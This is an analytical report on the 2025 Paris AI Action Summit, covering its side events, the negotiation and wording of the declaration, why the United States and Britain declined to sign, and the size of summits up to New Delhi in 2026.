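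The entrepreneur Rudy Lellouche had a stand there for Aive, a video start-up with 25 employees. He complained to Rose that he heard "a lot of words" but found it hard to learn what help was available to companies. Antoine Blondeau, a French venture capitalist, urged founders to consider European stock markets instead of automatically choosing the NASDAQ, though his own firm is based in San Francisco.

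There is little public record of deals made at Station F. *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), by the state export agency Business France, lists the week's big investment pledges, such as the Emirati data centre, but links none of them to Business Day. It quotes the heads of two start-ups, one in drone software and one in drug discovery, who had come to meet partners, but neither named a contract. The meetings may still have led to deals, since few companies sign with a partner on the day they meet and many don't announce the deals they sign.

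Varza was also one of the summit's envoys, so her description of the day is close to an official one. She wrote that the Bletchley summit took place when discussion of AI was very different and concentrated on limiting the threat and the existential risks, and that Paris would continue to explore risks but would also highlight the opportunities. This overstated the attention Business Day gave to risks. Of the six round tables, only the one on cyber security was mainly about a danger, and its speakers came from companies that sell security or IT services. Elsewhere in the building, Google offered masterclasses and ten start-ups pitched with OVHcloud, a French cloud company. The day ended with what Varza called a "BIG, FAT PARTY", with OpenAI among the hosts.

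### The rules for side events

The clash with the leaders' plenary was deliberate, or at least resulted from the conditions for official recognition. Under the AI Action Summit's charter for side events, daytime events had to take place on 11 February, in or near Paris, and only evening events could use the other days of the week. Organisers applied to the summit team, and their events had to fit one of the summit's five themes. Organisers could not charge for entry or expect support from the French government. In return, they could use the summit's logo.

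Organisers of official side events had to agree to promote the summit and its objectives, but this doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from criticising the summit. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management, helped to run one of these events and then wrote for RUSI that the summit was a setback for managing AI risk worldwide.

After the event, each organiser had to submit a paper summarising the results. The charter did not specify who would read or answer these papers, and the leaders would already have left by the time the organisers wrote them.

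### Energy, democracy and a simulated attack

The Ministry for the Ecological Transition held a forum on sustainable AI, the *Forum pour l'IA durable*, from 9:00 to 17:30. Its programme opened with the minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, and a keynote by Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. The morning's speakers included sustainability directors from Nvidia and Google, the chief energy economist of the International Energy Agency and a German state secretary. One round table was about whether people would use AI to fight forest fires or to generate pictures of cats.

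In the afternoon, Sasha Luccioni was to speak about energy efficiency as a measure of a model's quality, alongside performance. Standards experts then had half an hour to discuss their plan for measuring a model's environmental impact. This is hard to measure, partly because it is not obvious where a model begins and ends. All this was far more attention than the environment got at the forum on Monday.

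The École normale supérieure (ENS) held a day called "AI in the city", with talks on education, law, climate and cinema. Hundreds of people came, according to ENS's *AI in the city*. As part of the event, about 70 students had been meeting as an assembly since Monday to question experts from the summit and draft a roadmap for AI that would serve democracy. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, started the assembly with ENS and Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizens' debates. Frédéric Worms, the school's director, promised the students that experts and policymakers would carry their work forward. But the students were due to finish their report at the end of the two days, after the leaders had closed the summit.

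In the evening, Prime Minister François Bayrou opened a discussion at the ENS on digital monopolies and democracy. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit and chaired the school's board, was on the panel with Benoît Cœuré, head of the French competition authority; Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal; and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the sponsors of the school's events.

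The third event was a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber, a centre for the French cyber security industry. ANSSI, the state's cyber security agency, organised it because it thought AI experts and security experts did not work together enough. The Élysée had announced between 250 and 300 participants. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives the actual number as nearly 250, but this seems to include about 50 facilitators and observers, whom the agency's later report counts separately from the 200 professionals.

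They worked through two scenarios in which attackers compromise an AI system's supply chain, meaning the data, models and software its owner gets from others. ANSSI's press release gives a related example, in which an attacker could tamper with the training of a warehouse's video surveillance to make it ignore anyone dressed in a certain colour. The agency added that this would be very complicated, and that conventional attacks, such as hijacking an administrator's account, remained the most credible threat.

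The participants represented more than 70 companies and 20 nationalities, and eleven questions guided their discussion. They recommended that organisations run penetration tests on models, keep training environments strictly separate from systems in daily use, and issue security alerts that data scientists can understand. ANSSI published the recommendations in *AI & Cyber* in September 2025, with a kit in English so that others could repeat the exercise, and noted that they committed neither the participants nor the organisers. Like the Bletchley roundtables, the exercise gave experts a concrete case to argue over, but ANSSI does not mention any ministers attending.

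### Where the safety specialists met

DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a consultancy's analysis, reports that the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute. It does not name the panels. The removal was not complete, since McDermid sat on a panel at the Grand Palais about trust, governance and the industry's commitments, along with a Japanese vice minister and the head of research at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. The panellists reached no firm conclusions.

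Those commitments were discussed in more detail on Tuesday afternoon at the OECD's headquarters, at an event whose hosts included SaferAI, the OECD and a UN human rights project. One panel discussed how to make developers' safety frameworks auditable, so that an outsider could check whether a company follows its own plan. The OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* lists speakers from the European Commission, the French testing laboratory LNE, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. No individual developer had a speaker on the panel, but it provided much of the follow-up to Seoul that Campos and Touzet had found lacking in the main programme. Touzet chaired it and Campos gave the closing remarks.

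They later wrote that the side events showed a year of progress in research on managing AI risk. They were partly praising their own event, but Riana Pfefferkorn also told Stanford HAI that she had noticed safety research at the side events growing deeper and more diverse.

On the same morning as the plenary, Sorbonne University and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, held a session on how AI safety institutes can give policymakers evidence. The British institute was due to take part, and the hosts hoped its French and European counterparts would join too (Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks*).

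China used the side events to introduce an institute of its own. The official list of side events described the China AI Safety and Development Association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. More than 150 people registered on site for its one-day conference. The speakers included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Max Tegmark, who argued for proving safety first, as he had at the OECD the week before (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025)). Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, argued that countries could mostly handle deepfakes at home, but that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depended on co-ordination among the few countries that have the technology.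 Chinese officials, who had not been part of Sunak's small group at Bletchley, could discuss the subject here in public with Western safety researchers, although no agreements could be made at the event.

Some safety meetings did include government officials. On Monday the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, held a forum and dinner where McDermid saw more current and former ministers in one place than ever before. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, spoke there about the importance of safety. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, called for co-operation on AI safety that would transcend geopolitics (Tsinghua CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). The international network of AI safety institutes, which has ten founding members and does not include China, held its second meeting while delegates were in town (Australian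 Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*).

A British official who attended the summit told DGA Group that the French had invited 1,000 people, "950 of whom were irrelevant" to the challenges of frontier models. Even by that harsh count, about 50 relevant people were in Paris, but the programme had no single room for them like those at Bletchley.

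### Who had to choose

The summit closed in the early afternoon (Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*), so only the morning events overlapped with the leaders' plenary. The times below come from the OECD's calendar and the hosts' announcements, including Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI and the Future of Democracy*. Wavestone, a consultancy that took part in the crisis exercise, places it in the afternoon (*AI Action Summit 2025*).

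| Time on 11 February | Subject | Main hosts | Same time as the plenary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 9:00 | Business Day | Bpifrance, France Digitale, Numeum, Station F | In the morning |
| 9:00–17:30 | Sustainable AI | Ministry for the Ecological Transition | In the morning |
| 9:00–12:00 | Civil society in AI governance | Renaissance Numérique and six others | Yes |
| 9:30–12:45 | Data governance and privacy | OECD, French and Korean data protection authorities | Yes |
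| 10:30–12:30 | AI safety institutes | Sorbonne University, CeSIA | Yes |
| 12:30–19:30 | Integrity of information | Viginum, OECD | Briefly at most |
| 13:00–18:00 | Standards and risk management | OECD, SaferAI and others | No |
| Afternoon | Cyber crisis exercise | ANSSI | No |
| 18:00–20:00 | AI and democracy | Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Paris Bar | No |

The civil society meeting, on how to strengthen civil society in AI governance, had the worst time slot. It overlapped with the leaders' speeches, so anyone from an NGO who was invited to hear them had to miss most of either the speeches or the meeting.

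The afternoon's side events overlapped. Standards specialists had one discussion at the OECD and another at the ecology ministry. IEEE, the engineers' association, and the UN's telecommunications agency could each send different people to the two buildings. An NGO with one delegate in Paris would have had to choose one of the two discussions and miss the crisis exercise and the debate on information.

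Politicians could move more easily between the summit and the side events. Macron and Chappaz both appeared at the Grand Palais and at Station F that day. The programme for the sustainable AI forum included Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire. Australia, which supported the declaration, co-chaired official side events with Malaysia on safe AI in their region. Specialists therefore met representatives of the governments behind the declaration, but its text was not open to change at the side events.

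Myers West doubted that the Grand Palais was the right place to look for influence. That week, she and Kak wrote in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race "outside the Summit, in closed door conversations". One closed-door event in Paris was an invitation-only breakfast for about 40 entrepreneurs and financiers at the National Assembly on Tuesday morning. Walt, who attended, reported that they discussed whether European founders were ambitious enough.

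## How and when the declaration was negotiated

Government officials negotiated the wording of the Paris declaration and had almost finished it before AI Action Week began. None of the week's events was assigned to write it. The European Union's member states approved the declaration on the evening of Thursday 6 February, the first day of the science conference at Palaiseau. France had opened the summit's preparations to far more people than Britain did in 2023, but most of them worked on the summit's projects rather than the declaration.

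### Contact groups, steering committee and consultations

Five contact groups, one for each of the summit's themes, met regularly from summer 2024. Governments, companies, researchers and NGOs took part. The Élysée counted more than 700 participants and the French foreign ministry more than 800. The higher figure may be a later count, or a mix-up with the 800 companies and civil society organisations that Anne Bouverot said her team had consulted.

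The Élysée's press kit gives a rough idea of each group's size. The last column has the declaration passage closest to each group's subject.

| Theme | Envoy in charge | Participants, as far as known | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people | A "platform and incubator" for public interest AI |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, researchers and others | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
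| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations gave their views | An observatory on AI's energy use; a mention of intellectual property |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations, around 30 companies | A paragraph on trust and safety |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier, with India as co-chair of the group | 70 partners | Support for a dialogue and a scientific panel under the UN |

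The Élysée made the groups responsible for building the summit's outcomes together. They could do this for a project such as the public interest platform, which needed money and partners more than agreed wording. Tisné's group met three times from June, and on 10 February Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported that a partnership called Current AI was going ahead as planned. It had $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce, several foundations and others. Current AI is probably the same project as the platform, because their aims match so closely.

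A steering committee met five times and gave the groups "high-level guidelines", so it could influence which subjects reached the declaration. The Élysée does not describe it as negotiating or approving the text. The committee included representatives from about 40 countries and international institutions according to the Élysée, or about 30 according to the foreign ministry, as well as members from universities, companies and civil society.

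The public could contribute through a citizens' consultation, which drew several thousand contributions. Its organisers included the French National Digital Council, the online platform Make.org and The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. More than 500 organisations also attended five meetings for civil society. These consultations could only advise, but some of the advice may have got through. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Nick Moës, the director of The Future Society, said that the energy observatory was in line with recommendations his organisation had received. (The International Energy Agency may of course have wanted an observatory anyway.)

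On Sunday 9 February, ministers were also due to meet in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that works with the OECD. The Élysée announced that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, would join them to agree on an action plan for GPAI's own work in 2025. The announcement gave the ministers no role in the summit declaration. By the time of the meeting it was late for them to have one, because the EU had voted three days earlier.

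### The talks between governments

Sherpas and other officials negotiated the wording. Governments keep such talks confidential, but EU documents give an unusually exact timetable, because the European Commission needed the member states' permission first to negotiate a text and then to endorse it.

The following dates come from the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the member states that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse the resulting statements. On 2 December they authorised it to negotiate. The Commission then showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February.

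The next day, the member states' ambassadors decided to approve the text in writing. The Council's secretariat asked each government to answer "YES or NO" by noon on Thursday 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The secretariat extended the deadline twice. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote ended at 19:09 that evening, with every member state in favour.

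Italy voted for the declaration but attached a reservation about the public interest platform, which the text described as launched. Italy said it would decide later whether to join, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

The list of 58 signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes all 27 EU countries. Nearly half of the countries that signed in Paris had therefore approved the text on the Union's behalf before the forum opened, in a vote where they could accept or reject it but no longer amend it.

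Earlier summits were similar in this respect. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) shows that the Commission asked the member states for their endorsement for the Seoul summit on 8 May 2024, 13 days before the leaders met. British officials had aimed to settle the Bletchley declaration a week before that summit.

The timetable was awkward for the United States. Axios reported that the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting, but Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 15 days before the Commission submitted the final version in Brussels. In that time, the new administration would have had to work out its position on AI and persuade dozens of governments to accept it, while EU officials were already on their third draft.

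### Three versions of the text

It is possible to check how much changed in the last twelve days, because three versions are public. Transformer published a leaked draft dated 30 January in the week before the summit. The Council of the EU circulated its copy on 7 February, and the Canadian government published the text that the signatories adopted on 11 February. These are the differences:

| | Leaked draft, 30 January | EU copy, 7 February | Adopted text, 11 February |
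|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Existing work on AI governance | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as 30 January |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | None in the leaked copy | In a footnote to the title | No footnote on the Canadian page |
| UN development goals | "SDGs" | "SDGs" | Name spelled out |

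Apart from these differences and a few details of layout and capital letters, the wording is the same in all three. The missing footnote may not be a real difference, because the Élysée's copy of the adopted text has a footnote mark at the same place in the title. The Canadian government may have left the note out when it put the text on its website.

The one remaining difference of substance is the sentence on the mapping, which was part of the work of Verdier's group, which had set out to survey who was doing what in AI governance. The EU copy may reproduce an older version of the declaration, in which case the member states voted on a sentence that France had already replaced. This is the simpler explanation, because otherwise officials must have added the mapping after 30 January and then restored the January wording exactly before the summit, including "take notes" where diplomats normally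 write "take note". But that is still possible, since the Council described the text of 4 February as the final version, revised after comments from the member states, and the cover note of 7 February mentions only a small change to the title.

Other slips survived. In all three versions, the signatories want to learn more about AI and jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the first word should be "through". The error was easy to fix, so either nobody was still editing the text by the end of January, or those who noticed preferred not to change wording that so many governments had agreed on.

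The January draft was also in the past tense. Eleven days before the summit opened, it already included the words "We have discussed, at a Summit for the first time", referring to issues of AI and energy. The draft listed an observatory, shared knowledge and a showcase of energy-saving innovations as results of this discussion. Diplomats usually write communiqués this way because people read them after the event, and the preparatory work had included energy. The passage did not change in response to what speakers said about energy at the Grand Palais, or at the ecology ministry's forum on sustainable AI on the day of adoption.

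The declaration also omits Modi's announcement that India would host the next summit, though it lists other coming events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand. France and India may have agreed on the host beforehand and kept the news for Modi's speech, but no one added it to the text afterwards.

According to the declaration's opening sentence, "participants from over 100 countries", including companies, researchers and civil society, have identified priorities and launched actions, but the Canadian list of signatories had only 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The unions, NGOs and executives at the forum had no opportunity to approve what the declaration said in their name. On Tuesday afternoon, after the leaders had left the hall, heise online reported that the exact wording was not yet known, although the leaked text gave a good indication of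 it.

### What Seoul had promised for Paris

At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without precautions, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to those thresholds. Transformer quotes their "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. This was a fairly weak commitment, since they could meet it by considering proposals and rejecting them. The Paris declaration contains no thresholds, mentions no proposals for them and sets no later date.

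The science days included a panel on risk thresholds, but it took place the morning after the EU vote, by which time the governments that would have to adopt a threshold had stopped negotiating.

Companies had separately promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks explaining which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. There was more progress on this promise, with several companies making new commitments before Paris. Most of the discussion of those commitments took place outside the summit itself, in hotels and at the OECD.

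Poupard's contact group included both companies and governments, so it would have been a natural place to review these commitments. If it did review them, the declaration does not include the result. The signatories only "note the voluntary commitments launched" at the earlier summits. In diplomatic language, noting something is weaker than welcoming it and creates no expectation of follow-up.

The signatories promise to keep addressing only one specific set of risks, those to the integrity of information. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had also warned of deliberate misuse and loss of control. The January draft already had the same paragraph on trust and safety, so the range of risks had been narrowed before the leak, well before Vance's speech.

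### How the two refusals became known

Before the summit began, Transformer wrote that the words "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" made it doubtful that the Trump administration would sign the declaration. It also quoted Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, who thought Britain should strongly consider refusing if the United States did. On Monday 10 February, sources told Axios that the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft. By Tuesday morning, before the plenary, Hürriyet Daily News carried an AFP report that Britain might not sign either.

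When journalists asked on Tuesday whether Britain had signed the declaration, Downing Street at first refused to comment on "live" discussions in Paris, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit*. Officials may still have been talking, or London may not have wanted to embarrass its hosts before the summit ended. The Prime Minister's spokesman said only that Britain would sign what was in its national interest. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported the confirmation and the reasons at 16:54, several hours after the leaders had finished.

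The Élysée said that more countries might sign the declaration in the hours after the summit, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. There is no indication that they could still change the wording.

### The American reasons

The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. Vance's speech is the closest thing to an official explanation, but it covers his general view of regulation without identifying which passages of the declaration he rejected.

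Other people supplied the details, mostly without giving their names:

- According to Politico, as heise online relayed it, the obstacle was the language on sustainable and inclusive AI.
- Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report, has an official who was present for the talks and whose country signed. This official said that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off.
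- Storyfa, reposting The Times, reports that the United States had pushed for the removal of wording on open, inclusive and sustainable AI and on international frameworks.
- RUSI relays another report from The Times, on the first day of the summit, that the Americans wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

The account from the official in the talks deserves the most weight. It does not rule out the others, since an administration that disliked multilateral language could easily have disliked the environmental language too.

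The demands in RUSI's account can be partly checked against the drafts. Existential risk was already absent on 30 January. France may have agreed by then to leave it out, but it probably needed little persuading, because Bouverot had dismissed such risks as science fiction. The references to the UN and the environment were in the January draft and are still in the adopted text, so if the Americans did ask for their removal, they did not get it.

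France might have had good reasons to refuse. The energy observatory and the UN dialogue were among the few specific things in the declaration, and India and many developing countries wanted a larger role for international co-operation. Cutting these passages after 6 February would also have required the EU's member states to approve a different text. The previous vote had taken less than two days, so there was time for another, but the other signatories would also have had to accept the cuts.

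### The British reasons

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but did not sign because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes Downing Street denying that it had followed Washington: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". On the same day, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, was less specific, telling Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with".

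Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated the explanation in almost the same words in a letter more than five months later. But a person close to the government had told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". It is hard to see how a non-binding text could be both too vague to be useful and too restrictive to sign, unless different people in London objected to different parts.

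The official reason about national security fits the text, which does not mention the subject. If the EU's footnote was in the adopted version, the signatories had limited themselves to civil uses of AI. The declaration could still have covered the dangers Britain had concentrated on at Bletchley, such as a criminal using a commercial model for a cyber attack. The complaint about global governance is also understandable, because on that subject the text does little more than list existing bodies and support two future ones at the UN.

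These reasons don't fully explain why Britain refused to sign at all. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain could have signed and stated a reservation, as Italy had done in Brussels. According to some reports summarised by heise online, London saw little sense in a joint declaration without the United States, the leading AI country, and didn't want to oppose it. Downing Street's denial is some evidence against this, but the American position probably made the refusal easier.

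### Did anyone offer changes?

Britain did seek changes. In a written answer on 7 March, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had not been able to agree on every part of the declaration. She did not say which passages Britain had tried to change, when it had proposed the changes or how France had replied.

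A more direct question, put in the House of Lords on 12 February, was whether the government intended to suggest any amendments. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied two weeks later with the same two objections and did not answer the part about amendments. He said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team throughout the summit, so the refusal probably did not surprise the hosts, though his remark doesn't show what the two sides discussed.

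Any changes Britain won must have been made before 30 January. The paragraph on safety is the same in the leaked draft and the adopted text, and neither mentions national security. The EU copy includes a sentence on mapping AI governance that would have given Britain slightly more of the clarity it wanted, but that sentence is not in the version Britain had to accept or refuse. France may have privately offered compromises that London thought inadequate, but if so, none went into the declaration.

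At the summit, Britain did sign narrower agreements on sustainability, cyber security and the effects of AI on the workforce. Unlike the declaration, these allowed a government to support one part of the French programme without endorsing the rest.

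## Whether the format made the negotiation shallower

France invited about a hundred countries to Paris, and the resulting declaration was short and non-binding but still failed to win over the United States and Britain. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told the Euronews reporter Pascale Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the smallest common denominator often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Her think tank had co-hosted the civil society meeting on the morning of the plenary. She doubted that the signatories shared any understanding of the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", and thought they had only agreed to talk more about fundamental rights. She did like the planned observatory for AI's energy use.

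If Galissaire is right, a smaller group of governments could have agreed on more. Most of the other critics attacked the result without blaming the number of countries. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the leaked draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute objected to other omissions, such as the harms AI already causes and the trouble smaller countries have getting computing power.

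Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, the economic upheaval he expected and the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI. It would be odd to negotiate the last of these with China present, so his list implies a smaller meeting, although he did not ask for one.

CSIS, which came closest to judging the format itself, thought that inviting more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest and investment. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on the UN and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The UN is the largest forum of all, so these officials probably did not think size was the only problem.

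### Breadth as an aim

Before the summit, the organisers pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. France was one of the seven, according to the French foreign ministry. A meeting of eleven friendly governments might have produced a stronger text, but it would have left those 119 countries out. Broad participation was one of the summit's aims, so it is unfair to treat it only as a drawback.

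There was some progress on this. The French foreign ministry reports that seven states (Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda) announced an interest in joining the 44 members of GPAI. Announcing an interest costs little, but these are the kind of countries that a summit for the leading AI powers would not invite. (Rwanda, which was at Bletchley, is the exception.)

Some projects also launched that week without needing everyone's agreement. Current AI, the $400 million partnership, needed only the agreement of its funders. eWeek reported a new coalition that offered open-source tools for protecting children online. Even the public interest platform in the declaration was not a project of all the signatories. The English text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website credits its launch to "founding members", and a footnote in the French text on the Gendarmerie nationale's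 website apparently lists them: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

So nine countries went ahead and about fifty others signed a text that mentioned it. This is a sensible way to get something done at a large summit. France could have done the same for frontier AI by gathering the governments and companies willing to go further on testing, as Sunak had done at Bletchley. The case for a broad summit does not explain why it didn't.

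### Legitimacy, efficiency and two tracks

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, tried to get the benefits of both formats. They wrote this policy memo before the Paris summit, but it reached the preprint server arXiv only in January 2026. Its thirty authors, who did not all agree with every recommendation, include Robert Trager of Oxford, the senior author; Yoshua Bengio; and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on Bletchley.

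The memo treats the guest list as a choice between legitimacy and efficiency. It defines legitimacy as outsiders recognising a summit as fair, representative and entitled to decide. Inviting every country gives a summit the most legitimacy, but a large and varied group is harder to manage, loses focus and may struggle to agree on anything. A small group of countries with advanced AI is more efficient, meaning it can reach concrete results more easily, but it has to explain why it includes those countries and not others.

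Their answer was to run two tracks at each summit:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance of the most capable AI systems | AI in the public interest and its wider effects on society |
| Governments | A core group chosen by published criteria, such as AI capabilities and jurisdiction over leading developers | A broader group, invited by the host or proposed by the Track 1 countries |
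| Companies | Leading AI developers, possibly as observers | Open to wider participation |
| Who sets the agenda | The Track 1 countries | The host |
| Political declaration | Yes, if the summit has one | Other results possible |

Velasco and colleagues named 16 likely members of Track 1. Eleven are the governments behind the safety-testing statement at Bletchley, and the others are China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The proposed group is therefore less exclusive than Sunak's, and China's presence would make some conversations about security harder. The proposal would have changed little about the Paris week. The forum, the cultural weekend and most of the side events would fit into Track 2, which Velasco and colleagues modelled partly on the French plans. The main addition would have been a room and time for the 16 governments to negotiate.

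The weak point is legitimacy, because no African or Latin American country is on the list, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all attended the Bletchley summit. The Track 1 countries would also choose the hosts and make up the steering committee. A government in Track 2 might reasonably conclude that the important decisions were being made in Track 1.

### Does a larger group have to agree on less?

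Political scientists call this the broader-deeper trade-off. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) sets out the usual argument that countries can co-operate more deeply if their agreement leaves out those least willing to co-operate. He doubted that this holds in general. In his model, the trade-off appears only if all members have to adopt the same policy. If each can commit to a different level, reluctant members no longer hold back the others.

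This fits Paris rather well. The declaration was a single text for all governments, so a trade-off was likely. The platform and the narrower agreements let each government choose how much to commit to, and Britain signed several of the agreements.

The evidence from treaties is mixed. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a paper on environmental agreements, cites an example from earlier research in which countries around the Mediterranean reached consensus on a plan by removing all meaningful restrictions. But across more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950, more specific obligations had only a small and statistically insignificant negative effect on how many countries joined. This counts against a strong trade-off between specific terms and wide participation. However, whether demanding terms keep countries out is a slightly different question from whether the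 summit's format made the negotiation shallower, and a treaty is a much more serious commitment than a summit declaration.

People expect large groups to have trouble because the number of pairs that can disagree grows faster than the number of parties. Each of *n* parties can disagree with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Group | Parties | Pairs |
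|---|---|---|
| Governments behind the Bletchley testing statement | 11 | 55 |
| Likely members of Track 1 | 16 | 120 |
| Parties to the Bletchley declaration | 29 | 406 |
| Countries at the Paris summit, roughly | 100 | 4,950 |

When a group grows from 11 parties to 100, its size increases about ninefold and the number of pairs ninetyfold. The pair count is only an illustration, because nobody negotiates a declaration pair by pair. The host circulates a draft and collects comments, so 100 governments send about 100 sets of comments, and most pairs of countries have no dispute over AI.

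Countries also negotiate in blocs. The 60 Paris signatories make 1,770 pairs, but if the European Commission spoke for all 27 EU countries, there would be only 33 parties and 528 pairs. The same adjustment for the six EU countries at Bletchley leaves 253 pairs. On that count, Paris had about twice as many pairs as Bletchley. The formula also gives every pair the same weight, although a disagreement between the US and China can matter far more than most others.

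### Other explanations for the thin text

The host's choice of subjects probably mattered more than the number of guests. According to the memo, each summit's focus largely followed the host's national priorities. France wanted to talk about growth, jobs, energy and the public interest, among other things, and the declaration has something on each of these. A short text on so many subjects will be shallow on all of them, however few governments write it. The hosts had shown little interest in catastrophic risk, so a smaller summit with the same agenda would have been very unlikely to produce a section on loss of control.

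The second explanation is the new American administration, which, as Davies notes, had rescinded its predecessor's AI safety initiatives in January. A smaller format would not have avoided this problem, because no small group of AI powers could have left out the United States. It might have made the problem worse, because one refusal among 11 governments is more damaging than one among 60.

The refusals also count against Galissaire's argument. If negotiators had cut the declaration down to what every government could accept, every government should have signed it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". That is plausible for the United States, but Britain complained that the text had too little on security and global governance. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that the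 declaration's weakness had led countries not to sign, which fits the British explanation but not the American one. According to CSIS, his own institute had urged governments to refuse.

The timetable does not explain much either, because sherpas can write a strong text in advance if their governments want one. British officials had also prepared the Bletchley declaration before the delegates arrived, and its 29 parties, including China, still agreed to warn of catastrophic harm.

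The earlier summits do not show a simple link between size and depth either. At Bletchley, the smaller group went further on testing, as the trade-off predicts, but at Seoul the larger group went further on risk thresholds. The promise to work on them was in the ministers' statement, which had 28 parties, and not in the leaders' declaration, which had 11.

A small group of capable participants may also agree on something and then not do it. Only twenty companies had promised safety frameworks in connection with the Seoul summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had failed to publish one. These were companies rather than governments, and the 12 that complied did more than the Paris declaration required of any signatory.

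### New Delhi, February 2026

India repeated the French design on a much larger scale. Its AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, and the organisers extended it from five days to six. Seven working groups prepared the summit, which included an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, a research symposium on 18 February, and a leaders' plenary on 19 February, with a roundtable for chief executives and government leaders that evening. India recorded 600,000 participants (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*), about 4,000 times the attendance at Bletchley.

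Many of these people could not get near the leaders. The organisers closed the venue to the public on the day of the plenary, even to visitors who had registered for it. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald, complained that the programme that day left no time for dialogue or dissent. Before the event, the AI Now Institute (2026) had written that the second day of these summits was consistently reserved for closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly anyone from civil society. This describes Bletchley well but Paris less well, because in Paris the press could hear the main speeches on the second day and the private dinner was on the first.

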